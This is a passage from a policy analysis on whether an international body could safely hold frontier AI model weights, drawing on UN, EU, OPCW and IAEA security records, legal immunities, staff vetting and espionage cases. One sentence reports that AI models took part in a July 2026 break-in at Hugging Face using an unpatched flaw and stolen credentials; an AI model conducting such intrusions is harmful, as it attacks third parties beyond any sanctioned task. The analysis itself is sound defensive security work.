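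Security officers also need other departments to follow the rules. One told the inspectors that colleagues often see security policies as an "impediment to speed of delivery". Many organizations had no penalty between embarrassment and formal discipline. The IAEA, by contrast, temporarily suspends a person's access to its computer systems after repeated warnings. The inspectors thought this worked partly because the head of the agency supported it. This counts in favour of the IAEA as a possible model for a custodian of AI weights, although the review does not show how often the agency uses the penalty.

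A custodian would need far more people than most of these organizations had. The draft SL5 standard requires two of the most trusted staff to be in the protected area at all times. Filling two posts for all 168 hours of the week takes 336 hours of work, or about ten people if each works an average of 35 hours a week after holidays and sickness. Keeping one more person on duty around the clock to watch the office network brings the total to about fifteen, not counting managers, engineers or guards.

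### What organizations spend

The review quotes an estimate from a 2018 meeting of the UN system's security officers that less than 1% of UN spending went to IT and less than 1% of that went to information security, compared with an industry average of around 7%. By that estimate, less than $100,000 of every $1 billion the UN spent went to information security. If the 7% also refers to a share of IT spending, matching it would have raised the amount to less than $700,000, because the IT budget was so small.

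These numbers are too unreliable to use for budgeting. Flores Callejas and colleagues tried to collect better ones and concluded, as the 2018 meeting had, that the true figures were elusive. Organizations generally do not track security spending separately. They spread it over staff, equipment and operations, and fund some of it through voluntary contributions outside the regular budget.

The OPCW, which is not part of the UN system, shows how far one organization can be from the UN estimate of 0.01%. That share of its 2026 budget of €82.9 million would be about €8,300. Its members added more than 200 times that amount to its special security fund for the year, although not all of it is for computer security. The UN estimate is better evidence that security was a low priority in 2018 than of what any one organization spends now.

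Most organizations told the inspectors that their security funding had grown between 2015 and 2020, but staffing had not kept pace. One said the cost of protecting itself had tripled over two budget cycles. Some of the new money may have come from other IT work, such as replacing old applications, which are themselves a security risk.

The usual budget cycle can be too short for security projects that take several years and too slow for threats that appear mid-cycle. The IAEA and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) have special funds for major projects, which can help with both problems if the rules let managers spend the money quickly. WIPO also links every security measure to a stated need of the organization, which makes it easier to see what a cut would leave unprotected. The inspectors stress that an organization's spending is a poor measure of how well it is protected.

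A custodian's staff would not be expensive by government standards. At an assumed $150,000 each, the fifteen people would cost $2.25 million a year, less than a quarter of what an SL4 attacker could spend on one operation. The building, equipment and outside testing would add to that. But an organization that devoted 0.01% of its spending to security would need an annual budget of $22.5 billion to pay them. The custodian would need its own budget, based on what it has to protect.

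### Who can give orders

No single body was in charge of security across the UN system in 2021. The organizations' security officers met in a committee called the Information Security Special Interest Group, and most found it useful for exchanging information. The group could not order an organization to do anything, and it had no staff to carry out what its members agreed. Some members ran whole departments, but others held junior posts and could not make commitments on behalf of their organizations.

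The nearest thing to a central security service was the UN International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides shared computing services to UN bodies and other international organizations. It offered 13 security services in 2021, all optional. Twenty of the organizations the unit oversees were using or had used at least one of them, but the UN Secretariat had used none. Seven had used the service that looks for unpatched flaws and other weaknesses, and five had used the shared centre that monitors networks for attacks.

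Price was one reason for the low uptake. UNICC isn't allowed to charge more than its costs, so clients have to pay in advance for the development of a new service. The price per client falls as more join, but many can't afford to join until it has fallen. Organizations' satisfaction with the services ranged from very high to very low, and some thought private companies offered better value.

In its case for a shared security fund, UNICC (2024) argues that attackers can enter through a poorly defended agency and move from there into a better defended one. UNICC would receive the money, so it has an interest in the argument, but the 2019 intruders moved in much the same way from a server in Vienna to the human rights office in Geneva. A custodian inside the UN system would therefore have to keep its network separate from those of other UN agencies, even where sharing would be cheaper.

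The Secretary-General has some authority within the Secretariat. Since 2020 the agreements that set senior officials' objectives have covered computer security. But those agreements do not bind the specialised agencies.

### What has changed since 2021

The inspectors made five formal recommendations. In its official response, the United Nations (2022) said that the organizations supported them.

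| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| By 2022, heads of organizations report on security to their governing bodies | Some organizations replied that their existing reports might already be enough |
| Governing bodies give guidance on improvements | Organizations replied that improvements would need more money |
| UNICC sets up a trust fund for shared security by the end of 2022 | UNICC opened an account in 2022 and launched the fund in April 2024 |
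| The General Assembly takes note of the fund proposal and invites donations | In December 2023, a session late, the Assembly asked for the relevant recommendations to be carried out |
| The Secretary-General reports on bringing physical and computer security closer together | The UN replied that its IT office would lead on computer security and its safety department would keep to physical security |

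It is hard to say how fully the organizations carried out the first two. The Joint Inspection Unit's *The Evolution of JIU Recommendation Monitoring and Tracking Systems over the Years* describes a public dashboard, online since May 2026, that shows the status of the unit's recommendations in 28 organizations. But the organizations report their own progress, and the *JIU Recommendations* page says the unit does not systematically verify it.

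In the reply on the fifth recommendation, some organizations feared that their physical security units would absorb computer security, which the inspectors did not want either. The UN's safety department and IT office work together on attacks that combine digital and physical methods. But thieves who want model weights could combine a stolen password with a bribed guard, and two departments with separate chiefs may each see only half of the plan. A custodian would do better with one person responsible for both physical and computer security.

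The trust fund is small. When it launched the fund, UNICC (2024) presented it as a direct response to the inspectors and said that Luxembourg, the first donor, had pledged €2.5 million over five years. That is €500,000 a year, or about €10,400 for each of the 48 organizations that UNICC was protecting in 2025. Spain also made a pledge in 2025. Donors sit on the committee that governs the fund. This is reasonable for a shared service but would be awkward for a custodian of AI weights, because a government that wanted the weights could gain influence over the budget for guarding them.

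UNICC has grown much more than one would expect from the fund. By 2024 it had over 200 security practitioners, which it says was ten times as many as any other UN body. UNICC's *Biennial Report 2024-2025* (2026) describes a round-the-clock monitoring centre that covered more than 80,000 devices in 2024 and more than 100,000 in 2025. In a 2025 survey, 94% of respondents were satisfied with UNICC's security services, a clear improvement on the mixed reviews of 2021, although organizations that had never signed up would not have been asked.

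The scale of this work also casts doubt on the old spending estimate. Assuming each practitioner costs $100,000 a year, 200 of them cost $20 million. If that were 0.01% of spending, total spending would be $200 billion, far more than the whole UN system spends.

Some of UNICC's other figures are hard to interpret. It detected a 500% increase in attacks on the UN system between 2021 and 2023, but it was also gaining clients, so it would have detected more attacks even if the total number had not changed. Its biennial report gives the number of organizations it protects as 48 in one place and more than 70 in another, possibly because they were counted differently. As of 2024, whether an agency used UNICC's services still depended on whether it could pay.

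A custodian could buy some of what it needs from UNICC. UNICC's listed services include searching for flaws, testing defences by attacking them, investigating incidents and advising security chiefs. In January 2025 UNICC launched a private cloud for sensitive data, whose participating organizations have a say over costs. These services would suit the custodian's office network, but the weights should not go in a shared cloud, because SL5 requires them to stay on an isolated network. The custodian would also have to vet anyone from UNICC who could reach its systems. Consultants make up 317 of UNICC's 687 personnel, and the inspectors had listed reliance on unknown or unvetted staff among the drawbacks of outside providers.

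### Audits and budget cuts

Auditors can find problems that an organization would not report about itself. Between July 2024 and June 2025, the UN's internal auditors completed five audits covering the Secretariat's IT office and made 29 recommendations, according to the Office of Internal Oversight Services (2025). Those numbers show that the auditors are paying attention to IT, but they don't measure how serious the problems were.

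The auditors are also short of money. They aim to examine every critical or high risk within three years, but for two years they have had fewer resources than planned because of the UN's finances, and they now need longer. They issued 37 of the 41 audit reports planned for 2024, nine of them late. Hiring restrictions have also left unfilled most of the new investigator posts the General Assembly approved.

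Member states cut the UN's 2026 budget by more than the Secretary-General had proposed, according to IISD, a research organization that follows UN negotiations. Organizations rarely budget for security separately, so outsiders may not see when it is cut. A manager could leave a security post empty for a year, or postpone replacing an old system, without anyone voting to weaken security.

Cuts may also push organizations towards shared services. UNICC signed 814 agreements with its clients in 2025, up from 753 the year before, and plans a budget of about $270 million for 2026–27, up from $260 million for the previous two years. Shared services could improve security in small agencies that had nobody to watch their networks at night. Agencies would still need their own staff who know which systems matter most and can act when UNICC raises an alarm.

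A custodian should secure its funding before accepting any weights. Member states often pay late, and the custodian would need the same number of guards even when they did. The founding agreement could require a reserve covering, say, two years of security costs, and oblige the custodian to return or destroy the weights if the reserve fell below a set level.

### The European Union's binding rules

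The EU has gone further than the UN by making common security rules compulsory. Regulation 2023/2841, adopted in December 2023, applies to all EU institutions, bodies and agencies. Each must set up a system to manage security risks, assess its defences at least every two years and adopt a security plan. It must also warn the institutions' shared security service, CERT-EU, within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. A board, made up mainly of representatives of the institutions, monitors compliance and can issue warnings.

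Every institution should now have a security plan, since the deadline was 8 January 2026, but some may have missed it, and others may not have carried out their plans yet. Under a separate law, the Cyber Solidarity Act, the European Commission is contributing €36 million in new money over three years to a reserve of private companies that can help with major incidents. EU institutions can call on the reserve, but they share it with the member states and some other countries.

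The UN could not easily copy this, because its specialised agencies rest on separate treaties, whereas the EU can pass laws that bind all its institutions. A new custodian would find it easier, because its founders could write security duties, reporting deadlines and outside inspections into its founding treaty. The EU's example supports doing so, though it is too recent to show that binding rules reduce the number of successful attacks.

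### Less time to install patches

A published patch helps attackers as well as defenders. Attackers compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the flaw was. Then they write code to exploit it and search the internet for machines that still run the old version. This used to take skilled people days or weeks, so an organization that installed patches within a month was often safe. An AI model can do much of the comparing and writing in far less time. It can also work on many patches at once, whereas a human team has to choose the most promising.

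AI also finds previously unknown flaws. If the software's maker finds one first, it can issue a patch, which the organization then has to install. An attacker who finds one first can use it before any patch exists. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models used a flaw for which there was no patch. They had also obtained login credentials, so limits on what each account can do might still have slowed them down.

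As more software flaws are discovered, the people who install patches have more work. Suppose a team can install 80 patches a day, roughly the ICRC's load in 2021, and the number arriving rises to 100 a day. After 60 working days it has a backlog of 1,200, any one of which may be the patch that would have prevented an attack. The team must be able to pick out the urgent ones, so it needs an accurate list of the organization's software and of which machines are open to the internet.

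Urgent fixes can also arrive outside working hours. If a software maker publishes a fix at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the IT officer returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, the organization is exposed for 63 hours before anyone reads the notice. Such a delay mattered less when attackers needed a week to exploit a flaw. It could easily happen in the 10 organizations where IT officers covered security alongside other duties in 2021. Automatic installation helps with routine updates, and a shared service can watch for urgent ones, but someone has to be on call with the authority to disconnect a system without waiting for the department that owns it to agree.

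Patching quickly also has risks, because an update can break the system it is meant to protect, as may have happened in the American outages of November 2026. A custodian running a model for hospitals would have to test each update before installing it, and would be exposed to attack during the testing. With only a few staff, it could reduce the problem by running as little software as possible, so that there were fewer patches to test.

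Software updates are much easier to manage in a sealed vault. Because the vault is air-gapped, the custodian can take weeks to test an update before carrying it in on a drive, while the office network would need urgent patches within hours, including at weekends. The custodian must still check the drive, because an attacker could hide malicious code in the update.

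## Legal immunity, host states and staff vetting

Even a well-funded custodian needs premises in some country and staff. International law bars the host state, the country where an organization has its seat, from interfering with the organization. The same rules leave the organization to investigate its own breaches and vet its own staff, and most organizations are poorly equipped to do either.

### What a host may not do

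Most of these rules are modelled on the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the UN adopted in February 1946. The convention makes the UN's premises and archives inviolable, so a state may not enter or search them without the UN's consent. UN property is also immune from search, confiscation and "any other form of interference", whether by a government, a court or a parliament. According to Flores Callejas and colleagues, lawyers now take this immunity to cover digital property.

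The convention covers only the UN, so other bodies need their own treaties. The International Criminal Court signed a headquarters agreement with the Netherlands in 2007. Dutch officials on duty need consent from the Registrar, who runs the court's administration, or from a delegate to enter its premises. Nobody may enforce a court order or seize private property there without the Registrar's consent. Dutch law applies inside the building except where it conflicts with the court's own rules. If the two sides disagree about whether there is a conflict, the court's rules apply until the dispute is settled.

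Rules like the UN's would give a custodian of AI weights substantial protection. If the United States hosted the vault and ordered the custodian to withhold a model from foreigners, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026, the order would be unlawful interference under those rules. The UN may also export articles for its official use despite national restrictions, and its sealed bags have the same immunity as diplomatic ones. A custodian with these rights could probably send encrypted drives abroad without customs officers opening them. But the company supplying the models would not have this immunity, so the United States could forbid it to deposit its next model.

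The 1946 text bans confiscation only of the UN's own property, and deposited weights would probably still belong to the supplier. Its rule on archives also covers documents the UN merely holds, but a lawyer could dispute whether terabytes of numbers count as a document. The ICC agreement has better wording, as it refers to documents "in whatever form". A custodian's founders could avoid the dispute by naming model weights in the treaty.

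### What a host must do

The Netherlands must take "all effective and adequate measures" to protect the ICC from intruders, and must send police if the Registrar asks. If the electricity or telephone service fails, the court gets the same priority as essential Dutch agencies. A custodian that ran a model for users would rely heavily on a similar promise on electricity, because AI chips use a lot of power.

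The agreement also commits the two sides to cooperate on security, but only in general terms. Dutch intelligence went beyond guarding the building when it stopped the Russian team outside the OPCW in 2018, and a custodian could not count on every host having an intelligence service as capable or as willing.

Some routine clauses would be risky for a vault. In a fire or other emergency, or when they reasonably believe one is about to happen, the Dutch authorities may presume consent to enter if they cannot reach the Registrar or a delegate in time. When the authorities ask, the Registrar must arrange for utility workers to inspect and repair pipes and cables on the premises. The Registrar must also give the host state the name of every staff member entitled to carry a gun, and the type and number of the weapon.

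These rules are sensible for a court, but a host that wanted to steal weights could stage a fire alarm or put its own people in a repair crew, and it would already know who the armed guards were. The custodian can make this harder by keeping someone with authority on call at all hours and running pipes and cables outside the protected area. It can also escort repair crews, as the draft SL5 standard requires, but firefighters are unlikely to wait for an escort.

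### The cost of keeping investigators out

When thieves steal from a company, the police can get a warrant, seize computers and question employees. At an inviolable organization, the police can do very little until the organization agrees, and it may have no staff who can do that work themselves.

Laws that require companies to report breaches might formally apply on the ICC's premises, but no regulator could enforce them against the court because it is immune from legal process. The 1946 convention does require the UN to cooperate "at all times" with national authorities in the administration of justice. Flores Callejas and colleagues explain that this duty applies only where cooperation would not compromise an organization's independence in doing its work. They conclude that cooperation is voluntary in practice and that there is no duty to report an incident. A custodian with the same status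 could lawfully choose not to tell its host state about a theft. It could also choose not to tell the supplier, unless the treaty or the deposit contract said otherwise.

A supplier might have no way to recover its losses either. The UN is immune from lawsuits unless it expressly waives that immunity, and even a waiver does not let a successful plaintiff seize UN assets to collect. As of 2021, none of the organizations in the UN review had reported buying insurance against cyberattacks. A company depositing a model should insist on binding arbitration and on a fund or insurance policy to pay any award.

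Staff also have immunities, but under the 1946 convention most UN officials are immune from legal process only for what they do in their official capacity, which would hardly include copying weights for a foreign government. The ICC agreement goes further and protects staff from arrest and from seizure of their personal baggage. Dutch officers may inspect the baggage only if they have serious grounds to believe it contains prohibited or controlled goods, and the staff member must be present.

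If a custodian's staff had the same protection, airport police would find it harder to stop an employee carrying the weights on a portable drive than to stop an ordinary thief. At the ICC, whoever can waive immunity must do so when the immunity would impede justice, but the police would need a waiver before the plane left. A custodian should therefore search its staff whenever they leave the vault, and its founders should grant narrower immunities than the ICC's.

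### Asking a government for help

About a third of the organizations in the 2021 review said they reported incidents to national law enforcement, and few did so routinely. Most of those that had dealt with national authorities decided case by case whether to involve them. Many preferred informal contacts and used them only for serious attacks that might affect the host country or the organization's reputation. Few wanted closer contact, even where national investigators were more capable than their own staff.

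Some of this caution is reasonable. An investigation can expose confidential data or disrupt work, and may not identify the attacker. Officials also told the inspectors that their organizations could not reliably trace attacks and saw little benefit in trying. But Flores Callejas and colleagues also found that security staff often did not understand what the law allowed, and some officials admitted that their organizations had neglected the option.

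In the better-prepared organizations, the affected department judges how serious the intrusion is, lawyers advise on immunity, technical staff gather the evidence, and top management makes the decision. The request then normally goes through diplomatic channels. That may be too slow for a custodian of AI weights, because an intruder could copy out 1.4 terabytes in about 31 hours at 100 megabits per second. The custodian therefore needs to decide in advance whom it will call and what they may see.

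Some of the people the inspectors interviewed said that national authorities often had intelligence about an attack on a UN body but did not know which organization to tell, or how, and that organizations had missed chances to defend themselves as a result. Organizations that want to report an attack may not know whom to tell either, because in some countries a computer emergency team and an intelligence agency both handle such cases. A custodian could fix this easily, since it would have one main host and could exchange the names and phone numbers of duty officers with it.

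If one member's investigators helped after a breach, the other members would be hard to reassure. Investigators need logs, network plans and lists of accounts, and may want copies of whole disks, all of which would be useful to anyone planning a later break-in. China could reasonably suspect that American investigators had learned how to break in, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese investigators. A private security company, like the one that worked for the ICRC, is easier to accept, but it also has a home government. The members could agree beforehand on a panel of investigators from several countries, with at least two working together. That would slow the response somewhat, though probably less than an argument among members during the breach.

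The usual procedure for staff suspected of crimes is even less suitable. The organization lifts the person's immunity and refers the case to their own country to investigate and possibly prosecute. Flores Callejas and colleagues found that only one of the UN's referrals since 2007 involved a breach of information security. If an employee stole weights for their own government, this procedure would leave the case to the government that they stole for. A custodian's treaty should let the host state or a third country prosecute.

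### Vetting a multinational staff

A government that vets someone for secret work can check police, tax and intelligence files and send investigators to interview neighbours and former colleagues. An international organization has no such files or intelligence service. It can ask the applicant's own government, but that government may want the weights and would vouch for its own spy, so the other members would have little reason to trust its answer. EU and NATO countries accept one another's clearances, but they are allies working to common rules.

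Some personnel rules in the draft SL5 standard would work badly for an international staff. From the third of its five levels upwards, people must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth they must accept restrictions on where they work after they leave. In an international organization, almost every colleague is a foreign contact, and some staff may travel home to a country that wants the weights. The custodian could instead require staff to report contacts with officials of any government, including their own. It would struggle to enforce restrictions on later jobs if a former employee's own government wanted to hire them.

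AI companies have multinational staffs too. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. But the companies may soon have government help with personnel vetting, which a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists among the kinds of assistance that agencies can offer. The article suggests that the agencies keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation on each person's access.

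A custodian could ask its host for the same service, but the host's intelligence agency would have a large say in who guarded the weights. Giving every member a veto would remove that advantage but might leave too few candidates. If nine members each rejected a random 10% of applicants, only 39% would get past all nine. In practice, rivals would tend to reject each other's citizens, so the vetoes would not be random.

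The United States could influence hiring even without a veto. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it to that person's country, even inside the United States. If the weights were controlled, the supplier might need licences that took account of the nationalities of the custodian's staff. The US government could then refuse to allow the deposit until the custodian moved certain people to other work.

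An international body may be able to vet staff more freely than a company can. California gives job applicants the right to see some background reports that outside firms prepare on them. A witness told a US Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because an employer does not want to show a suspected spy the evidence. An organization whose own rules override local law would not face that restriction. It could ask very intrusive questions, but it would still lack the records needed to check the answers.

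### The intern at the International Criminal Court

In April 2022 a man with Brazilian papers in the name of Viktor Muller Ferreira flew to the Netherlands to begin an internship at the ICC. The Dutch civilian intelligence service, the AIVD (2022), identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of Russia's GRU. *Russian Spy Tried To Penetrate War Crimes Court, Say Dutch* (Kemp, 2022) reports that the immigration service refused him entry and sent him back on the first flight to Brazil, where police said they arrested him.

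The court was investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine and in the 2008 war in Georgia. As an intern, Cherkasov could have entered its building and used its computer systems. The AIVD thought he could have gathered intelligence, recruited sources and perhaps influenced criminal proceedings.

Russia rejected the story and, according to Reuters, its foreign ministry accused the Netherlands of planting information as part of an "anti-Russian campaign". The public account comes mostly from the Dutch, but it is detailed. The AIVD published a document that set out the man's cover story at length.

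Cherkasov had already passed the court's own selection and been accepted as an intern, according to DutchNews' *Dutch uncover Russian spy, trying to work for the International Criminal Court* (2022). It is hard to blame the court. Kemp reports that he had built his false identity over 12 years, and the AIVD explains that officers of this kind often remain undetected because they hide every link to Russia. A background check would have turned up a Brazilian with a plausible history. Repeating it every 13 months, as the draft SL5 standard requires for the most trusted staff, would mostly have confirmed the same history.

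Twelve years is far longer than any model stays at the frontier, so nobody would begin such an operation to steal one particular model. But a custodian would receive new models for as long as it existed, and an agent who got a job there could wait for one worth stealing.

The Dutch were able to act because Cherkasov had not yet started work. If he had already been on the staff, they would have had to deal with his immunities and persuade the court to remove him. The ICC agreement requires the court to tell the host about the appointment of its officials, but only after the fact. A custodian could send its host the names of candidates before appointing them, including interns and cleaners, and treat any objection as advice, but the host would be unlikely to object to its own agents.

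### Members and hosts that spy

The United States is a member of the UN and its host in New York. In April 2023, leaked Pentagon documents indicated that it had intercepted at least four of Secretary-General António Guterres's conversations with other UN officials, according to a Washington Post report cited in ABS-CBN News' *UN voices concern that US tapping its communications*. A White House official called the documents "incomplete snapshots in time" (South China Morning Post, *UN voices ‘concern’ at reports of US spying on UN chief*). The UN sent a note to the US mission and said publicly that such spying breached American obligations under the UN Charter and the 1946 convention, CNN (2023) reported.

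The IAEA has had a similar problem with Iran, one of its members. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, the agency stated in a 2025 report that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired highly confidential agency documents. They included questions that inspectors planned to ask Iran. In a reply that the IAEA circulated, Iran called the report as a whole "highly objectionable". It is unclear how Iran obtained the documents, and therefore whether the weakness was in the agency's computers or its staff. The case still counts against the IAEA as a model for a custodian, despite the agency's strict rules on computer use.

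Counting the Russian attempt on the OPCW, there are three organizations whose own members appear to have spied on them. Inviolability did not prevent any of this. It gave the UN grounds to protest, which has some diplomatic value but does not recover stolen files.

### Can rival members guard against one another?

A supporter of international custody could reply that this rivalry is useful. If American, Chinese and European staff must all be present when the vault opens, none of their governments can easily take the weights without the others noticing. The two-person rules in the draft SL5 standard rest on a similar idea and are meant partly to make up for the limits of private vetting.

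Some invented numbers show how much requiring two people to copy the weights can help. Suppose that ten people have access to the vault, that five intelligence services want the weights, and that each service has a 1% chance of controlling any given person. If one person can copy the weights alone, the chance that at least one service controls someone who could do it is about 40%. If copying takes two people, one service has to control both, and the chance that any of the five does is about 2%. Fixed pairs would lower that to about 0.25%, because the two agents would also have to be partners.

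If pairs are fixed, one partner has months to befriend, bribe or blackmail the other. The guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on suggests rotating these duties to reduce collusion. But with rotation, two agents of the same intelligence service will sooner or later share a shift. Rotating the pairs while always matching people from rival countries reduces both risks.

That rule works only if the custodian knows who its staff really work for. Cherkasov would have counted as a Brazilian, and the custodian might well have paired him with a Russian. The calculation also assumes that intelligence services recruit people independently, but a service with one agent inside would learn which colleagues were in debt or unhappy, making a second recruit easier to find. Pairing staff at the vault door also doesn't protect against a hacker on a connected system or a tampered drive from a supplier.

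Rival governments are less reliable guards. Russia and China also have missions to the UN in New York, but the public learned of the American interceptions from leaked American documents, not from a rival government. A state that discovers another's spying may stay silent to protect its own sources, because it is doing the same thing, or because it would rather steal its own copy of the weights.

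Members would be much better at noticing open acts, such as an unauthorized release or an attempt by the host to seize the drives. Each would then have a clear reason to object and a specific act to cite. Requiring several members' consent to open the vault makes sense for the same reason. Extra observers inside the vault are harder to justify, because one from each of nine members would give intelligence services nine more people to recruit.

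## Sensitive material that international bodies already guard

Governments that distrust one another already hand some of their secrets to international bodies. The OPCW holds data on chemical plants, and the IAEA holds records of civilian nuclear sites and owns a store of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. NATO and the European Union handle military and diplomatic secrets, though only among allies. These arrangements are the closest precedents for a custodian of AI weights. On the public evidence, most work fairly well, but each depends on conditions that might not hold for weights.

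### How the OPCW handles inspection data

States in the chemical weapons treaty declare their relevant plants, and inspectors check the declarations through visits that can expose a company's production methods or the layout of a military site. The confidentiality policy of the OPCW (2017) therefore sorts sensitive information into three classes, according to the damage that disclosure could do. "Restricted" covers material such as routine confidential letters, "Protected" typically covers inspection reports, and "Highly Protected" covers samples, site plans and customer lists. Each state classifies the information it supplies.

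OPCW staff of any rank need a work-related reason to read a confidential document. For the top class, Highly Protected, a manager must also set out each person's access in writing. A log records who saw what and when. Copying a Highly Protected document normally requires the recorded consent of a senior colleague, and every copy is numbered. As written, these rules resemble the two-person approval and access logs that RAND expects at SL3.

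The OPCW keeps confidential data on a separate system, which its auditors call the Security Critical Network. OPCW policy restricts access to the servers and requires repairs to be supervised. The policy's rules on computers do not mention an air gap, though they leave technical details to internal directives.

The OPCW's most effective safeguard is probably to avoid collecting secrets. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the treaty, limits inspectors to the minimum information they need. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up there, so a thief in The Hague cannot get them. A custodian of weights could not do this, because the deposit would be useless unless the vault held the complete file.

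Under the annex, a state also gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see information about that state. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave, which is longer than almost any model would stay valuable. However, the OPCW is not liable if its staff break confidentiality, and a company depositing a frontier model would be unwise to accept that rule.

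In 2014 the OPCW opened an encrypted online channel so that states could send it classified documents faster than by diplomatic pouch. The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026) reports that 69 states had registered by April 2026, and that 42 of the 72 annual declarations received for 2025 came through the channel. States have sent 2,588 documents through it since it opened, about 2,230 of them classified. New terms of use from the OPCW (2025) widened the range of classified documents that it can send back to states.

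This is a reasonable choice for an organization that exchanges documents with scores of governments. A custodian would probably face similar pressure to replace couriers with something faster, but the pressure would be easier to resist because a supplier that deposits a new model every three or four months can send each one by courier.

### What the OPCW's own auditors found

The OPCW publishes more about its weaknesses than most international bodies do. In 2019 its internal auditors examined who could log in to the Security Critical Network, which holds the organization's most sensitive data, and how well the organization recorded and monitored their activity. The audit covered January 2018 to June 2019, which includes the Russian attempt from the car park. The OPCW's *Annual Report of the Office of Internal Oversight* (2020) lists nine main recommendations from the audit, including four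 of the ten critical recommendations the auditors made on all subjects that year. The report does not describe the problems, so outsiders cannot tell whether a spy could have used them.

Another audit that year recommended a full inventory of software licences and fewer differences between the versions in use. Such an inventory would also help the OPCW patch its software.

The Director-General accepted every recommendation, but carrying them out took longer. By the end of 2019, the OPCW had implemented 137 (57%) of the 240 audit and evaluation recommendations made since 2014. The OPCW's *Annual Report of the Office of Internal Oversight* (2023) puts the rate for the previous five years at 66% by the end of 2022. Both figures include recommendations on subjects such as travel and recruitment, so they do not show how quickly the OPCW dealt with the four critical points about its network. The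 OPCW attributes some of the delay to a lack of resources.

The OPCW also counts its breaches of confidentiality. A performance report (OPCW, 2025) lists 14 for 2022, 26 for 2023 and 23 for 2024, against a ceiling of 14 or 15 a year. In 2023 and 2024, 4% of the breaches were in the highest-impact category, which works out at one each year. The report does not describe these highest-impact breaches.

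Governments cause many of the problems by sending confidential information insecurely. In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) says that handling errors by member states fell from 25 to 10 after it trained their officials. But total breaches fell only from 26 to 23. The two counts may not cover the same events, but if they do, breaches with other causes rose from 1 to 13. The OPCW should explain the difference.

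An organization that handles thousands of documents can survive a few mistakes a year, because each one exposes a small part of what it holds. A custodian of AI weights may hold only one or two models that matter, so a single serious breach could expose everything of value.

Improvements to physical security have also been slow. The OPCW finished rebuilding its entrance lobby in 2024, about three years after demonstrators forced their way in. It still needed €6 million to meet the UN's minimum standards, including €3 million for a new perimeter fence and equipment to detect intruders. The Netherlands, as host, had agreed to pay €1 million of that €3 million. The OPCW's security office has 44 posts, about three times the fifteen inner staff that a small vault would need, but it has to protect two sites and everyone who works in them.

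The OPCW's system works because its task is narrow and its rules are detailed. A vault for sealed weights would share this advantage, since its task would be even narrower. The OPCW's record is good evidence that an international body with rival members can handle secrets with discipline. It is much weaker evidence that such a body can keep out a leading state, because outsiders don't know how often one has tried to enter the Security Critical Network or whether one has succeeded.

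### The IAEA's inspection records

The IAEA keeps hundreds of thousands of documents on its checks of nuclear material. Until the last decade, it stored much of its data on an ageing mainframe computer. World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes revamp of IT system* reports that the replacement cost €41 million, took three years from 2015 and employed 150 in-house professionals. The cost is about half the OPCW's budget for 2026. Governments will evidently pay for a large secure system when they care enough about what it protects.

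The IAEA says the new system keeps confidential inspection data in an "autonomous IT environment". This suggests a network separate from the agency's ordinary one, although the description is the agency's own and not an auditor's. *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)* (Abazi and Coyne, 2018) explains that staff of the inspection department can now use the data from every office, subject to access controls. Inspectors need this to do their jobs, but it also gives a spy on the staff access to more data. Staff at a vault for AI weights would not need such access to the weights from their desks.

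The IAEA's best-known computer breaches reached less sensitive systems. In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details for more than 100 experts who had worked with the agency. The agency said the group had taken the details from an old IAEA server that was already shut down. In October 2013 the agency disclosed that malicious software had infected computers in common areas of its Vienna complex and had probably copied data from visitors' USB drives. It said its own network was unaffected.

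The old server is a warning for a custodian, which would have to retire drives regularly as models went out of date. Unused equipment can still hold secrets, and people tend to stop watching it.

Inspectors are also exposed when they travel. In 2011 the Associated Press reported that the agency was looking into whether Iranian officials had tampered with phones and laptops that inspectors left unattended during visits.

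In the agency's most serious known loss, Iran acquired confidential documents. The agency's isolated network is supposed to protect such records, but the documents may have left the agency on paper or with a staff member, so the loss does not prove that the network failed.

Isolation would suit sealed weights better than it suits inspection records, because the IAEA constantly has to bring in new data and write reports from it.

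### The uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's uranium bank is the closest thing to escrow that an international organization runs. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which can fuel power reactors but would need much more enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb. A country can apply to buy some if its supply is cut off for political reasons, it cannot get fuel on the market, and it meets conditions on inspection. The bank is meant to reassure countries that they do not need their own enrichment plants.

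The IAEA owns the uranium but does not guard it. The uranium is stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The plant, which had handled nuclear material for decades, runs the store, and Kazakhstan is responsible for its safety and security. The IAEA checks on the material and decides who may have it.

Donors paid for the bank in advance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million in 2006 if governments would add $100 million. The United States, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway supplied most of the rest. The $150 million was meant to cover the fuel and about 20 years of operation, while Kazakhstan pays for site costs such as heating, electricity and staff. Donors could fund a vault for AI weights the same way.

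The timetable is less encouraging. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010. The agency signed the agreement with Kazakhstan in August 2015 and opened the building in August 2017. The fuel arrived in October and December 2019, nine years after approval and thirteen after the first offer. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA also needed transit agreements with Russia and China. If governments approved a vault for weights today and it took as long, the first model would arrive at the end of 2035.

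A custodian of AI weights could move faster, since drives are much easier to transport than uranium and a vault can use an existing building. But most of the delay came from negotiation, site studies and safety work, and storing weights would avoid only some of that. A supplier acting alone can be quick. Russia already had the fuel and a guarded site at Angarsk in Siberia, and its reserve of about 120 tonnes was ready roughly a year after the IAEA's board approved the plan in November 2009. But Russia keeps the uranium until the IAEA asks for a delivery, so the reserve is less reassuring to a country that fears Russia will cut it off.

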